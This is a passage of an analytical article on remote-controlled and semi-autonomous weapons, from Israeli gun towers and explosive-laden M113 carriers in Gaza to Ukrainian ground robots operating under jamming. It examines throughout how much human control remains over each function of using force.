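A gun also changed the operator's job, which The Times of Israel compares to a combat sniper's. Private May Krispin, who drove the vehicles, said that male soldiers had driven them before but treated them "like a PlayStation", occasionally driving them up to petrol stations. The army responded by changing the drivers. Her story gives Alston's worry some support, although it concerns surveillance vehicles and comes from a soldier explaining why the army preferred women. Retired general Shlomo Brom gave Cook different reasons for choosing women for the gun towers: a shortage of men for combat units and a social taboo against risking women's lives.

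A later patrol robot, the Jaguar, addressed the problem of capture, which the US Army had declined to discuss for SWORDS. The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* reports that the Jaguar could disable its own sensitive parts and transmit its position, and that a person usually operated it remotely. A soldier said it could mount almost any weapon. None of these accounts describes a patrol vehicle shooting anyone.

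### Hebron and al-Aroub

In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled launchers in crowded places in the occupied West Bank. It put two turrets on a guard tower above the al-Aroub refugee camp and others in Hebron. The London Review of Books' *New Tech, Old War* dates the launcher at a Hebron checkpoint to September. The launchers fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. The operators sat inside a guard tower, much closer to their targets than the lookouts around Gaza were to theirs.

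Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, built the turrets in al-Aroub. Its chief executive, Michal Mor, said "a man in the loop" always decided on the legitimate target, and that a person also chose the ammunition. The soldier could pick someone out of a crowd and lock the turret onto a particular body part. Software then tracked the target and allowed the shot only after calculating the effects of distance, wind and speed.

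The operator aims the gun on a Gaza tower, but in al-Aroub the software did most of the aiming and also helped determine when the gun fired. A person still had to decide whether to fire and press the button, so Mor's phrase was accurate for those two functions. After pressing it, the soldier might have to wait, however briefly, while the software timed the shot. Mor's description does not cover what the soldier could do if the target raised his hands or a child ran past during that wait.

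The army said it was still testing the system and used only "nonlethal" ammunition. It argued that the technology kept soldiers out of danger, improved supervision, and let them aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies autonomous weapons, agreed that better aim and the absence of emotion could reduce violence.

This argument has some force for sponge-tipped bullets, since where they hit presumably matters. Dror Sadot of the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem pointed out that they can cause extreme pain and even kill. The argument has almost no force for tear gas, which can drift to families nearby even when tracking software puts the canister beside the right stone-thrower. Gas was the residents' main complaint. They said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in it, and Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, said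 people had learned not to open a door or window.

Residents also said the machines fired without warning. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described almost nightly clashes in which the gun was "even faster than the soldiers". Supporters of SWORDS had argued that an operator out of danger could take longer to decide. The accounts from Al-Aroub do not disprove that, since a soldier could think for a minute and then fire quickly, but residents noticed only the speed.

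Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, said residents feared misuse or hacking for which nobody would be held accountable, and resented being test subjects for an Israeli company. The army itself had called the deployment a test. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch described a slide towards "digital dehumanization".

The army and the residents could both be right, because the launchers may hit fewer people in the face with bullets but release far more gas. Medical records from before and after the installation, with the type of ammunition noted, would show whether the launchers reduced injuries, but neither side has offered any.

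Scharre thought that without international rules it was only a matter of time before such systems used deadly force. In the West Bank, the army already had a lethal alternative, Sentry Tech. By 2024, attackers had shown how the towers could fail. That year, Middle East Eye reported, citing Israeli Army Radio, that the military planned to install dozens of guns like those used around Gaza at settlement entrances and other points in the West Bank, and that production had begun.

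### 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups broke through the fence in many places, killed and abducted soldiers and civilians, and overran army bases. The barrier had cost $1.1 billion and included radar, cameras and remote-controlled weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. In its own summary, reported in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), the IDF said it had designed the barrier to control mass protests and stop small infiltrations, not to withstand a large surprise attack. Planners had expected a ground invasion at up to eight points, but Hamas had more than 60, the German broadcaster DW reported from the inquiry.

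A handful of remote guns can deal with four men walking towards a fence, but each gun can fire at only one place at a time, after one person has identified a target and another has approved it. Simultaneous attacks at dozens of points would therefore have strained the system even with every tower intact. The army had also reduced its troops along the border because it was confident in the barrier, according to Ynet's account of the inquiry.

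Page (2025), in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, reconstructs the assault from footage, official statements and press reports. He finds that small drones disabled the sensors and remotely operated machine guns in some of the towers. A few operators did fire. A captain in the southern brigade told Ynet (2023) that her sector's lookouts shot from a distance to slow the attackers, and kept working the cameras until the cameras also stopped working.

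The lookouts at Nahal Oz could still see the attack and report it. According to the IDF's inquiry, as reported in Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, one of them reported attackers at 6:31, before they reached the fence. At 6:38 another reported a new breach about a kilometre from the base. She and her colleagues tried to get a neighbouring outpost to fire mortars at it, but communications were failing and that outpost was also under attack. Four minutes later their platoon commander, Captain Shir Eilat, had put together a picture of enemy and Israeli positions for all forces in the area.

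The control room was as exposed as the rest of the base, which had one soldier guarding its gate. A separate inquiry, reported by Israel National News, found that the room was visible to the enemy and that Hamas had gathered a great deal of information about it. At 7:08 more than 40 attackers broke into the base. Eilat heard them approach the door and invoked the procedure for abandoning the position. Around noon attackers set fire to the command post and the room next to it, where lookouts and other soldiers were sheltering. Sixteen lookouts died at Nahal Oz, and the attackers took seven others to Gaza, according to Israel National News.

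Remote control had kept these women away from the fence but still close to the fighting, since the base was less than a kilometre from the border. Capturing that one room also put every gun controlled from it out of action.

Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* gives the fullest account of a shot fired that day. Isabella Sanger, a 23-year-old lookout, arrived in the control room to reinforce her colleagues and heard that all five of its guns were down. She knew the old system well and decided to check. She found one working camera, fired a test round, and saw that the gun still worked. She then identified attackers escaping in a stolen army Humvee, got clearance and opened fire.

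The men left the vehicle and took cover behind barriers, and Sanger's first shots missed. Another lookout advised her to wait until they moved into the open. She aimed at the place where they would reach the fence, fired again when they got there and killed them. This worked because the men had only one way to go. She did not learn that she had killed them until about two years later, when the army presented its inquiry to the lookouts.

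The operators still had the authority to ask for permission and shoot, but for much of the morning those at Yiftach had no gun they could use, as far as they knew. Sanger's initiative recovered one of the five weapons. Sanger also needed a colleague's judgement about timing and someone else's approval, and the outpost's soldiers had kept the attackers from capturing the base in the meantime.

Identifying the targets was harder than Ynet's account of Yiftach suggests. Near Nahal Oz that morning, helicopter pilots spotted another Humvee that attackers had stolen, and held their fire because it might contain kidnapped soldiers. Ynet does not explain how Sanger or the person who cleared her ruled that out before the first shots. They may have watched the men board. The men were on foot and in view by the time she killed them, so that decision was easier to justify than the decision to open fire.

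The inquiries deserve some caution as evidence. The investigators at Yiftach took no testimony from the lookouts, who complained about it. Ynet reported that a review panel later graded 25 of the army's investigations and found only nine thorough and reliable, including the one on the defence concept for the Gaza border. The panel placed the investigation of low-altitude threats, including drones, in the middle group, which was for work that was partial or lacking in conclusions. The official explanation of why the army relied on the barrier is therefore more credible than the explanation of how drones got to the towers so easily.

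Guns that could fire without an operator would not have helped where drones had wrecked the gun or its sensors, but elsewhere they might have gone on shooting after the attackers reached the control room. By then, however, the people crossing the fence included looters from Gaza, whom a Yiftach lookout saw on her screen, and captives whom the attackers were taking back with them. A gun that fired at anyone near the breach could have killed the captives.

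The army has added more remote-controlled guns while keeping human operators. *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) cites reports from human rights groups and local journalists of 23 cranes with remotely operated machine guns inside Gaza, in addition to the towers planned for the West Bank.

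## 2023–2026: remote-controlled bulldozers and explosive vehicles in the Gaza war

After Israeli ground forces entered Gaza in late October 2023, they increasingly used remote-controlled vehicles, including armoured bulldozers with nobody in the cab and old troop carriers that brought supplies or blew up beside buildings. Unlike the fixed gun towers on the Gaza boundary, these vehicles moved with the troops, and both types could do great damage without a gun.

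### The Panda bulldozer

The D9 is a very large bulldozer made by the American company Caterpillar. The IDF adds armour and uses it to open roads for troops, clear rubble and demolish houses. Panda is a robotics package that ELTA, a division of the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), installs on a D9 so that it can work without a driver. The Jerusalem Post says Panda has been in service since 2022. An AFP report carried by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World calls IAI's driverless D9 the Robdozer, which appears to be a D9 fitted with Panda.

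The operator uses a rugged tablet and a controller like a PlayStation's, according to *Meet Panda, IDF's driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire* (Shahaf, 2026). The screen shows the route, obstacles and live video. Project head Maayan, who gives only her first name for security reasons, said the designers wanted operating the bulldozer to feel somewhat like a computer game because young soldiers take to that easily.

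In the field, operators originally had to stay within 3 to 5 kilometres of the bulldozer. The Jerusalem Post reports that a recent change extended this to tens of kilometres. IAI's demonstrations covered much longer distances. In one that AFP watched, an operator at a military exhibition in Alabama controlled a bulldozer turning up soil in central Israel.

Distance alone adds little delay. Alabama is roughly 10,000 kilometres from Israel, and a signal in optical fibre covers that in about 0.05 seconds, so the operator would see the result of a command at least 0.1 seconds after giving it. Video compression and network equipment add more, and a relay through a satellite in high orbit would add about a quarter of a second each way. An operator can tolerate these delays when moving earth, because the earth stays still until the video updates. In combat, however, the connection may be worse than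 at a test site, and an enemy may try to disrupt it.

Panda can also do some jobs by itself. The operator can tell it to drive from one point to another, clear a route, or build an earth barrier of given dimensions. Maayan said a person would struggle to build a precise barrier at two in the morning, in fog or under fire, whereas for the machine tiredness and poor visibility "simply do not exist". The machine doesn't get tired, but fog also affects cameras. IAI has not published a comparison with human drivers to support her claim of greater precision.

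On most robots, automating the driving does not affect the decision to use force, but a bulldozer's movement can itself be the use of force. If an operator orders Panda to clear a route with a greenhouse on it, approving the route also approves destroying the greenhouse, whether or not the operator has noticed it. A person is still in the loop if someone checks what is on the route before the blade reaches it, but is only on the loop if they merely watch and can press stop. AFP reported that humans were operating these vehicles and described autonomy as a future possibility. None of the three automated tasks in Shahaf's article is the demolition of a house, although clearing a route through a town can easily involve demolishing one.

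### The converted M113

The M113 is an American armoured personnel carrier, a tracked vehicle that takes soldiers to the battlefield. Israel bought thousands in the 1970s, and their thin armour later became notorious. In 2014, seven Israeli soldiers died in an M113 in Shujaiya, a district of Gaza City. According to Tollast's *Israeli vehicles wrecked in Gaza may have been remote-controlled bombs*, the army had begun experimenting with remote-controlled M113s in 2013. Most of its other M113s were in storage or due to be scrapped.

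During the war the army converted some of these carriers into robots that it calls Iron Beasts. They take supplies to front-line troops and drive ahead of soldiers into places where the army suspects bombs. Soldiers have also loaded M113s with explosives, sent them into built-up areas and detonated them from a distance. A later version sets down its charge and drives away before the explosion, according to JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive*, which relays a September 2025 Israeli Army Radio report.

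The earliest public evidence of the bombs dates from 2024. In May the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which Tollast cites, quoted an officer who said the army sometimes used the carriers to blow up buildings at sites that "needed to be exposed". Photographs from Shujaiya in July showed two wrecked M113s, one barely recognisable after a huge explosion. Ynetnews' *How IDF uses explosive-laden APCs to clear booby-trapped areas in Gaza* reports that the army had also used the method in southern Lebanon before an operation near Gaza's Kamal Adwan Hospital, and that people in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem felt the blasts from the hospital operation.

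By June 2025 this was standard procedure, according to Israeli sources cited by The Jerusalem Post. In September, as the army prepared to advance into the centre of Gaza City, officers told the same newspaper that use had tripled on the orders of Major General Yaniv Asor, head of the IDF's Southern Command. They said the purposes were to set off bombs that militants had planted, destroy surveillance equipment, and kill hostile squads hiding nearby.

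Several shortages encouraged the change. JNS reports that the army first sent Pandas to clear streets, but that repairing or replacing them cost too much. Israeli security sources told Reuters that there were too few D9s after the United States paused sales in November 2024 over their use in demolishing homes. It had also paused deliveries of the Mark 84, a 2,000-pound air-dropped bomb, over concerns about its use in residential areas. Israel, meanwhile, had thousands of M113s that troops did not want to ride in. The military did not answer Reuters' questions about its reasons, but the explanations are consistent with each other. If they are correct, U.S. restrictions intended partly to protect residential areas led Israel to use another kind of large bomb there.

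### What Reuters could establish

The most detailed public account is *How Israel’s multi-ton truck bombs ripped through Gaza City*, by the Reuters journalists Le Poidevin, Abu Alkas and al-Mughrabi (31 December 2025). It covers Tel al-Hawa and Sabra, two neighbouring districts of Gaza City, in the six weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October. The journalists interviewed three Israeli security sources, a retired brigadier general, a reservist, officials in Gaza, three military experts and seven residents whose homes or neighbours' homes the explosions had destroyed or badly damaged. They also studied satellite images and drone footage, and visited the area in November.

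The experts estimated from the size of the cabin and the state of the wreckage that each vehicle had carried between 1 and 3 tons of explosives. Two of them said such an explosion could approach the power of a Mark 84 bomb. It could throw pieces of the vehicle hundreds of metres and might bring down a multi-storey building. At one site, the blast threw a vehicle track weighing hundreds of kilograms onto a roof.

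The satellite images showed that about 650 buildings in the two districts and their surroundings were destroyed between 1 September and 11 October. This count includes buildings destroyed by any means, not only by M113s. The army was also using bulldozers and air strikes, and air strikes on 7 and 8 September brought down two towers in the area. The Jerusalem Post noted that the cause of destruction cannot be determined from satellite images, and that militants' own booby traps may have done some of the damage.

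Mahmoud Basal, the spokesman for Gaza's rescue service, the Civil Defence, said the army had detonated hundreds of explosive vehicles between August and the ceasefire, and as many as 20 on some days. Reuters found physical evidence of far fewer. Two of the experts examined its footage and identified the wreckage of at least two exploded M113s. The Israeli military did not reply when Reuters asked how many it had detonated.

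These figures are not directly comparable. The 650 buildings average about 16 a day, close to Basal's 20 vehicles, but his figure is a daily maximum and covers a longer period. One explosion could also destroy several buildings or none. The investigation supports the conclusion that the army used these bombs widely, mainly because Israeli sources and residents independently described repeated use, but it does not show what share of the destruction the bombs caused.

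Hesham Badawi's case shows how hard it is to investigate the destruction of even one house. Badawi said an M113 destroyed his family's five-storey home in Tel al-Hawa on 14 September, leaving him and 41 relatives homeless. He was a few hundred metres away and heard at least five explosions, roughly five minutes apart. He said he had received no warning and that his relatives escaped "by a miracle". An air strike had already damaged the house earlier in the war. Two experts saw the remains of at least one exploded M113 in footage of the area, and satellite images showed that other buildings on the block were also gone. Reuters could not confirm every detail or find out what the army had been targeting.

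### Why the army destroyed the buildings

In August 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told reporters that Hamas had put explosive devices in "just about every single building" in the evacuated areas. He said Israel was therefore packing armored personnel carriers with explosives: "We detonate them, and they set off all the booby traps." The IDF told Reuters that it used what it calls engineering equipment only for "essential operational purposes", and said it reviewed targets before attacks and chose weapons to limit harm to civilians and their property.

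Hamas's spokesman, Hazem Qassem, denied that the group had booby-trapped buildings and said it could not have done so on the scale Israel claimed. He said the demolitions were meant to drive people out of the city, which Israel denies.

Neither account is fully convincing. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli footage has often shown secondary explosions, which are further blasts at the site after the first. If so, some buildings contained explosives, which is hard to reconcile with a complete denial, although these could have been stored munitions rather than booby traps. But secondary explosions at some sites don't show that almost every building in a district contained a bomb. The IDF could test Netanyahu's claim by publishing the intelligence and camera footage for a random sample of the destroyed buildings. Reuters asked for evidence that Hamas had used the buildings but received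 none.

The UN human rights office, two international law scholars and two of the military experts told Reuters that explosions this large in dense residential areas may have broken one or more rules of war. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN office for the occupied Palestinian territory, said that mass destruction isn't justified just because some buildings may be booby-trapped or Hamas snipers once used them. Destroying civilian property without military necessity could amount to wanton destruction, which is a war crime. Afonso Seixas Nunes, a law professor at Saint Louis University, said that a building can lose its protection if there is evidence that Hamas used it for military advantage.

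Whether demolishing a building was lawful therefore depends heavily on what the army knew about it. The legal case for demolishing a booby-trapped house on a street that troops must use is much stronger than the case for demolishing an empty house three streets away. The army's alternatives also matter. It had widely deployed the Ronnie, a small robot that inspects suspicious places and helps with bomb disposal. Searching hundreds of buildings with small robots would have been slow, and militants might have laid new bombs after the robots left. But because the army had these robots, it is harder to argue that soldiers had to choose between demolishing a building and walking into it.

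The Israeli military historian Danny Orbach defended the demolitions, telling Reuters that tunnels and booby traps made them necessary. He said the army was unprepared and had concluded that it could fight such a war only by "destroying all buildings above ground". His account explains how the army reached its policy, but that policy covers every building, whereas the law requires a reason for destroying each one.

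+972 Magazine's *Render it unusable*, an investigation into demolition by bulldozers and explosives, reports that some soldiers called the demolitions a systematic campaign to make Gaza unliveable. These soldiers may not speak for the whole army, and their accounts don't show why a commander chose a particular house in Tel al-Hawa. But what they said is a reason not to assume that booby traps explain every demolition.

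### Who chose the buildings

Nobody has published a full record of a mission with an explosive M113, but the accounts together suggest the following division of the eight functions. The roles of intelligence staff and commanders are partly inferred from the IDF's statement that it reviewed targets beforehand.

| Function | Who performed it | What limited that person |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Operator, by remote control; soldiers sometimes towed the vehicle or placed it with another robot | Rubble, enemy fire and the control link |
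| Search | Operator, through the cameras, after earlier surveillance by others | Cameras in the street cannot see inside houses |
| Detect | Soldiers and intelligence staff, mostly beforehand | Booby traps are hidden, and the blast could set them off without anyone having found them |
| Identify | Intelligence staff and commanders | The quality of their evidence about the building |
| Decide | Commanders | Orders from above, and the law as the IDF interpreted it |
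| Aim | Operator, by positioning the vehicle | The blast could reach well beyond the intended building |
| Fire | A person with a remote trigger | Knowledge of who was still nearby |
| Abort | The person with the trigger, or a commander | Time, and a working link |

People performed or directed every function. The remote control worked if the vehicle was in the right place and someone detonated it when ordered to. The dispute is about who or what the army was entitled to destroy, and commanders had decided that before the vehicle reached the building.

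The army chose a place first and then directed the vehicle's operator to it, whereas at a gun tower on the boundary, the operator usually saw a person first and an officer then decided whether to allow a shot. Asor ordered more use of the vehicles, and Netanyahu publicly defended the demolitions. The published evidence doesn't show who approved Badawi's house as a target, and it may have been a fairly junior commander applying a general order. Whoever approved it, the operator had little basis for judging whether the house was a lawful target, because a street camera doesn't show what intelligence the commander had.

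The operator, or whoever held the trigger, could still make a difference by stopping the detonation. Reuters found that most inhabitants, but not all, had fled before the demolitions. A person who saw a family in a doorway would have had a reason to stop, and the rule of precaution would require it if the attack had become unlawful. But the family might be in a back room, or around a corner and still within reach of the fragments. Someone detonating a ton or more of explosives would need to know who was anywhere in the surrounding houses, not just who was in the line of fire as with a rifle, and a camera on the vehicle could not show that.

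Air strikes raised the same problem without any ground robot. Amnesty International investigated at least 13 high-rise buildings that Israeli forces levelled from the air in September and October 2025. *Israel's systematic destruction of high-rise buildings must be investigated as war crimes* (Amnesty International, 2026) argues that statements by Defence Minister Israel Katz are further evidence about the motives. In Lebanon, Katz publicly called for the destruction of "all houses" in border villages before troops rigged homes with explosives and detonated them remotely, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in NDTV's *Israel Wiped Out Entire Lebanese Villages By Rigging Homes With Explosives*. A person triggered the weapons in each case, but if a minister's policy is to destroy every house, the operator's care will not make the choice of houses any more careful.

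### How many converted carriers there are

The officer in charge of the IDF's robotic systems, whom the IDF identifies only as Major A, gave The Jerusalem Post a tour of the base that develops them. The newspaper reported that "several hundred" Iron Beasts were in service and that thousands more were waiting for an upgrade, which takes several weeks per vehicle. But Israel's Channel 12, in a report relayed by the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, quoted a commander as saying that the rebuilding centre had produced 40 units the previous year and expected to produce 65 in 2026.

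These figures conflict if the centre makes all the converted carriers and produced few before 2025. Forty and 65 add up to only 105, and some of those would have been destroyed. Other workshops may have converted many of the carriers, or "several hundred" may include simpler conversions. Soldiers also towed some M113s into position, so the army did not need a fully robotic one for every explosion. That could also explain the hundreds of explosive-laden carriers that troops saw moving towards the Gaza border in September 2025.

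In the same month, a senior officer told Army Radio, "Imagine what 100 such robotic APCs could do", entering an area ahead of troops. He was presumably talking about 100 working together, but the remark would be odd if the army already had several hundred. Fully robotic carriers were therefore probably much scarcer in 2025 than carriers used as bombs. It remains uncertain whether the army had several hundred robotic ones by 2026. The number of explosions doesn't show how many there were, because a carrier that leaves its charge behind can make another trip.

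### Was Israel first?

Andrew Fox, a retired British major and fellow of the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, told AFP that Israel was likely the first to use remote-controlled combat machinery in an active war zone. John Spencer, who studies urban warfare at West Point, said that many armies had experimented with such machinery but that "nobody has seen direct deployment into active modern combat".

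These claims are wrong as general statements. In the Second World War the German army used the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle that an operator steered by cable and blew up beside its target. The army also had a larger radio-controlled carrier, the Borgward IV, which could drop its charge and drive back, much as the newer Israeli vehicles do. American soldiers used thousands of small robots against bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the US Army took armed SWORDS robots to Iraq in 2007, although they never fired at an enemy. Tollast notes that Russia and Ukraine had also tried ground robots in combat by July 2024.

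Spencer's word "modern" rules out the Goliath, and one could exclude bomb-disposal robots from "combat machinery". The claim is then that no army before Israel's had sent so many full-sized, remotely driven bulldozers and carriers into a city at war. This may well be true, but confirming it would require knowing how many vehicles Israel used and when, and comparing them with the Russian and Ukrainian fleets. An Israeli official made a similar but more modest point to AFP, saying that the army had used robotic tools for over a decade "but in very small numbers".

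### A robotics corps, and a carrier that would not stop

In February 2026 the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered the creation of a robotics corps, according to Channel 12. Other outlets reported the plan as new that summer. Shehadeh (2026), in *New Israeli robotics unit highlights military challenges as Lebanon talks continue*, linked an order for a special robotics unit to a mine explosion that had killed and wounded Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon. The two orders were probably stages of the same plan. In September Zamir said he had finalised a new branch for unmanned systems and artificial intelligence and would inaugurate it at Hanukkah, in December, according to JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems*.

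In support of the change, Zamir told a conference in Tel Aviv in December that 122 soldiers had died in the first stages of the fighting in Gaza City, but only three when troops returned in early 2025 with drones, robots and remote-controlled engineering vehicles (JNS, *IDF chief announces formation of new AI and space military branches*). Keeping soldiers out of booby-trapped streets probably accounts for some of the difference, but the army was also returning to an area where it had already fought, against an enemy that had taken heavy losses. Zamir also said that the new technology had "dramatically reduced" civilian casualties, but the JNS report includes no figures for this.

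By then the army was also using the machines outside Gaza. In November 2026 it showed what it called a fully integrated robotic combat team at Khiam in southern Lebanon. The New Arab's *Israeli army unveils new robotic system for attacks on southern Lebanon*, citing the Israeli newspaper Maariv, says the team combined crewless APCs and D9s with drones that can search and attack inside buildings and robotic dogs that look for explosives. The heavy vehicles could operate remotely or autonomously. Arutz Sheva's *מחסלים, הורסים ומטהרים* (2026), which introduces a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan, says that the army's robots can demolish buildings and kill militants from kilometres away, and that growing numbers are operating in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank. The article doesn't describe a particular killing or explain what the robots did in the West Bank.

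In mid-October an Israeli crew lost control of a robotic APC near the village of Ras al-Biyada in southern Lebanon. After a malfunction the vehicle kept moving and approached a Lebanese army post. The IDF sent an aircraft to destroy it, but the aircraft mistakenly targeted a crewed Lebanese army vehicle. The strikes landed nearby and hurt nobody, according to Israel National News' *Israeli robot APC goes rogue, IDF airstrikes nearly spark diplomatic crisis*, which also draws on Kan. The IDF confirmed it was investigating the incident.

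The report does not specify what failed or whether the APC was carrying explosives. The vehicle kept moving after its operator lost control, although a designer would normally want it to stop near another army's soldiers. People then had to make a second decision about force quickly, and they misidentified the target. The Lebanese army also has M113s, which might explain the confusion, though the published account doesn't give the type of vehicle the aircraft attacked. The strikes could have killed Lebanese soldiers during a ceasefire, even though people, not the robot, had decided to attack.

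Major A told The Jerusalem Post, "We always have a human operator in the loop, especially when pulling the trigger." No published account of the Gaza war describes an Israeli ground robot attacking on its own, but an officer's assurance is no substitute for independent verification. The word "especially" also leaves room for less human control over other functions. The Panda bulldozer already drives and clears routes by itself, and the remark about pulling the trigger doesn't apply to it. For explosive vehicles, his statement implies that a person sets off the charge, but it doesn't establish how much that person knows about the building.

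Major A also does not seem to regard the present arrangement as permanent. When Channel 12's reporter asked him about fully autonomous forces that attack targets alone, he smiled, called them his dream and said the technology was almost complete. Channel 12 found that none of the army's robotics experts would give a date for such forces.

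## 2024–2026: ground robots in Ukraine and control under jamming

American operators in Iraq lost their control links because of walls, faults and probably their own side's jammers. Russian forces in Ukraine jam the links deliberately and attack the slow-moving robots with drones, but Ukrainian units still complete tens of thousands of ground-robot missions a month.

### What the mission figures count

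Both armies use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera and often steers into a target. These drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so ground robots now carry many of the supplies and some of the wounded. Ukraine's robots completed 2,931 missions in November 2025, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026). They completed 7,511 in January 2026 and a record 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

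Much of the growth came from more units starting to use robots. Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of these units rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) lists 14,059 missions for May, an average of about 61 per unit, compared with about 64 in January.

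Units log each successful mission in the army's Delta software and earn points that they can exchange for equipment. The points give them a reason to record every success, and perhaps to count one trip as two. Failed missions earn no points and aren't included in the total, so it can't show how often jamming stopped a robot.

The ministry's announcements give no percentages for supply, evacuation, mining and combat. The Kyiv Independent says that the "vast majority" of missions are simple supply runs, and that the rest include evacuation, strikes, reconnaissance, laying and clearing mines, and launching drones. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) describes all 31,398 as supply and evacuation missions, which would exclude combat. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 7,000 missions in January* describes the January total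 as "combat and logistics missions". The series therefore shows how fast robot transport grew, but not how often robots fight.

Robots probably carry out only a small share of medical evacuations too, at most 0.3 per cent according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). A platoon commander told the Associated Press that wounded soldiers don't always agree to be evacuated by robot, and that his unit could lose three or four robots in a week (UNIAN's *Перша у світі бойова місія без людини* (2026)).

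Figures for Russian robots are less reliable. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 of them in 2026, but Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that its General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022. The higher count may include damaged robots and the lower only destroyed ones.

### An assault and a surrender

In December 2024 a spokesperson for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said on national television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with unmanned machines instead of infantry (Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024)). The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, wrote only that the attack had "reportedly" happened, on an unspecified date (*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024*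 (2024)).

Most of the detail about the assault comes from officers interviewed for *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), published by the newsletter The Counteroffensive. They said they had launched around 30 drones, including ground robots with machine guns and others that blew up at their targets. Each machine had its own operator. The soldiers rehearsed three times, and the attack took an hour or two. One robot got stuck in the mud. Infantry then moved in and took the position, which the machines could not have held alone for long.

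The officers also said they lost no drones to Russian jamming, which they credited to careful planning. This doesn't show that their links could withstand heavy jamming, because they would not say how they communicated and nobody has established how heavily the Russians were jamming at the time. The attack was also short and took the Russians by surprise. Every account of it originated with the brigade.

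There is video of the second case. On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025) reports that FPV drones and ground robots loaded with anti-tank mines had struck the Russian fortifications. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Ukrainian troops saw the message through a drone, and aerial drones guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered only afterwards.

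The footage makes the capture more credible than a statement alone would, but the brigade chose what to publish and did not give the date of the operation (Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025)). The brigade's claim that this was the first successful assault using only unmanned platforms is doubtful, since Khartiia had claimed much the same seven months earlier. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky made a similar claim, announcing that unmanned platforms alone had taken a position and prisoners for the first time (Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*).

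The two Russians survived because somebody read their cardboard sign in time and the robot did not explode. The drone's video had to reach a person, and that person or a colleague had to be able to stop the robot. The law of war protects soldiers who surrender, but a robot programmed to finish the attack if it lost its link could still have killed the two men.

### Ways to keep control

An army can try to keep the link working or reduce the robot's need for it. Each approach changes the operator's job:

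| Response to jamming | How it helps | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Another radio link | The robot switches to a frequency that the enemy is not jamming | Keeps full control, apart from any gap during the switch |
| Satellite link | The signal travels by way of a satellite, so hills and distance matter less | Can work from far away, but depends on whoever runs the satellites |
| Relay | A second drone or robot passes the signal on | Keeps control only while the relay survives, and someone has to position it |
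| Cable | Radio noise does not affect it | Keeps full control within the cable's length, but must avoid snags |
| Task-level autonomy | The robot can drive for a while without commands | Plans and supervises, and may see nothing while the link is down |

Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), citing the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, attributes Ukraine's success with ground robots to mobile satellite terminals. Most of these terminals use Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

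Operators had thought Starlink largely immune to jamming. In 2026 Russia began to deploy a jammer that could disrupt it over about 20 square kilometres, and Ukraine had identified around ten by the summer, according to Reuters (cited in HotNews.ro, *Rusia încearcă să bruieze sistemul Starlink al lui Elon Musk*). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Defence Ministry, said in November that Russia was fielding more of these jammers and camouflaging them (Mukhina, 2026, *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*).

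The jammers mainly protect places such as warehouses from aerial drones, and soldiers who spoke to the German broadcaster DW doubted that they made much difference (Fakti.bg's *Russia is jamming Starlink. Will this hinder Ukraine?*). They could matter more to a ground robot because it moves slowly. A circle of 20 square kilometres is about 5 kilometres across, a distance that an aircraft flying at 150 kilometres an hour would cover in two minutes and a robot driving at 5 kilometres an hour would cover in an hour.

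The satellites' owner can also interrupt the link. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80. Sources cited by Western media blamed the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Zelensky, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The restrictions ended after a week. Ground robots are probably too slow for such limits to affect them, but whoever can impose them can presumably also switch off a terminal.

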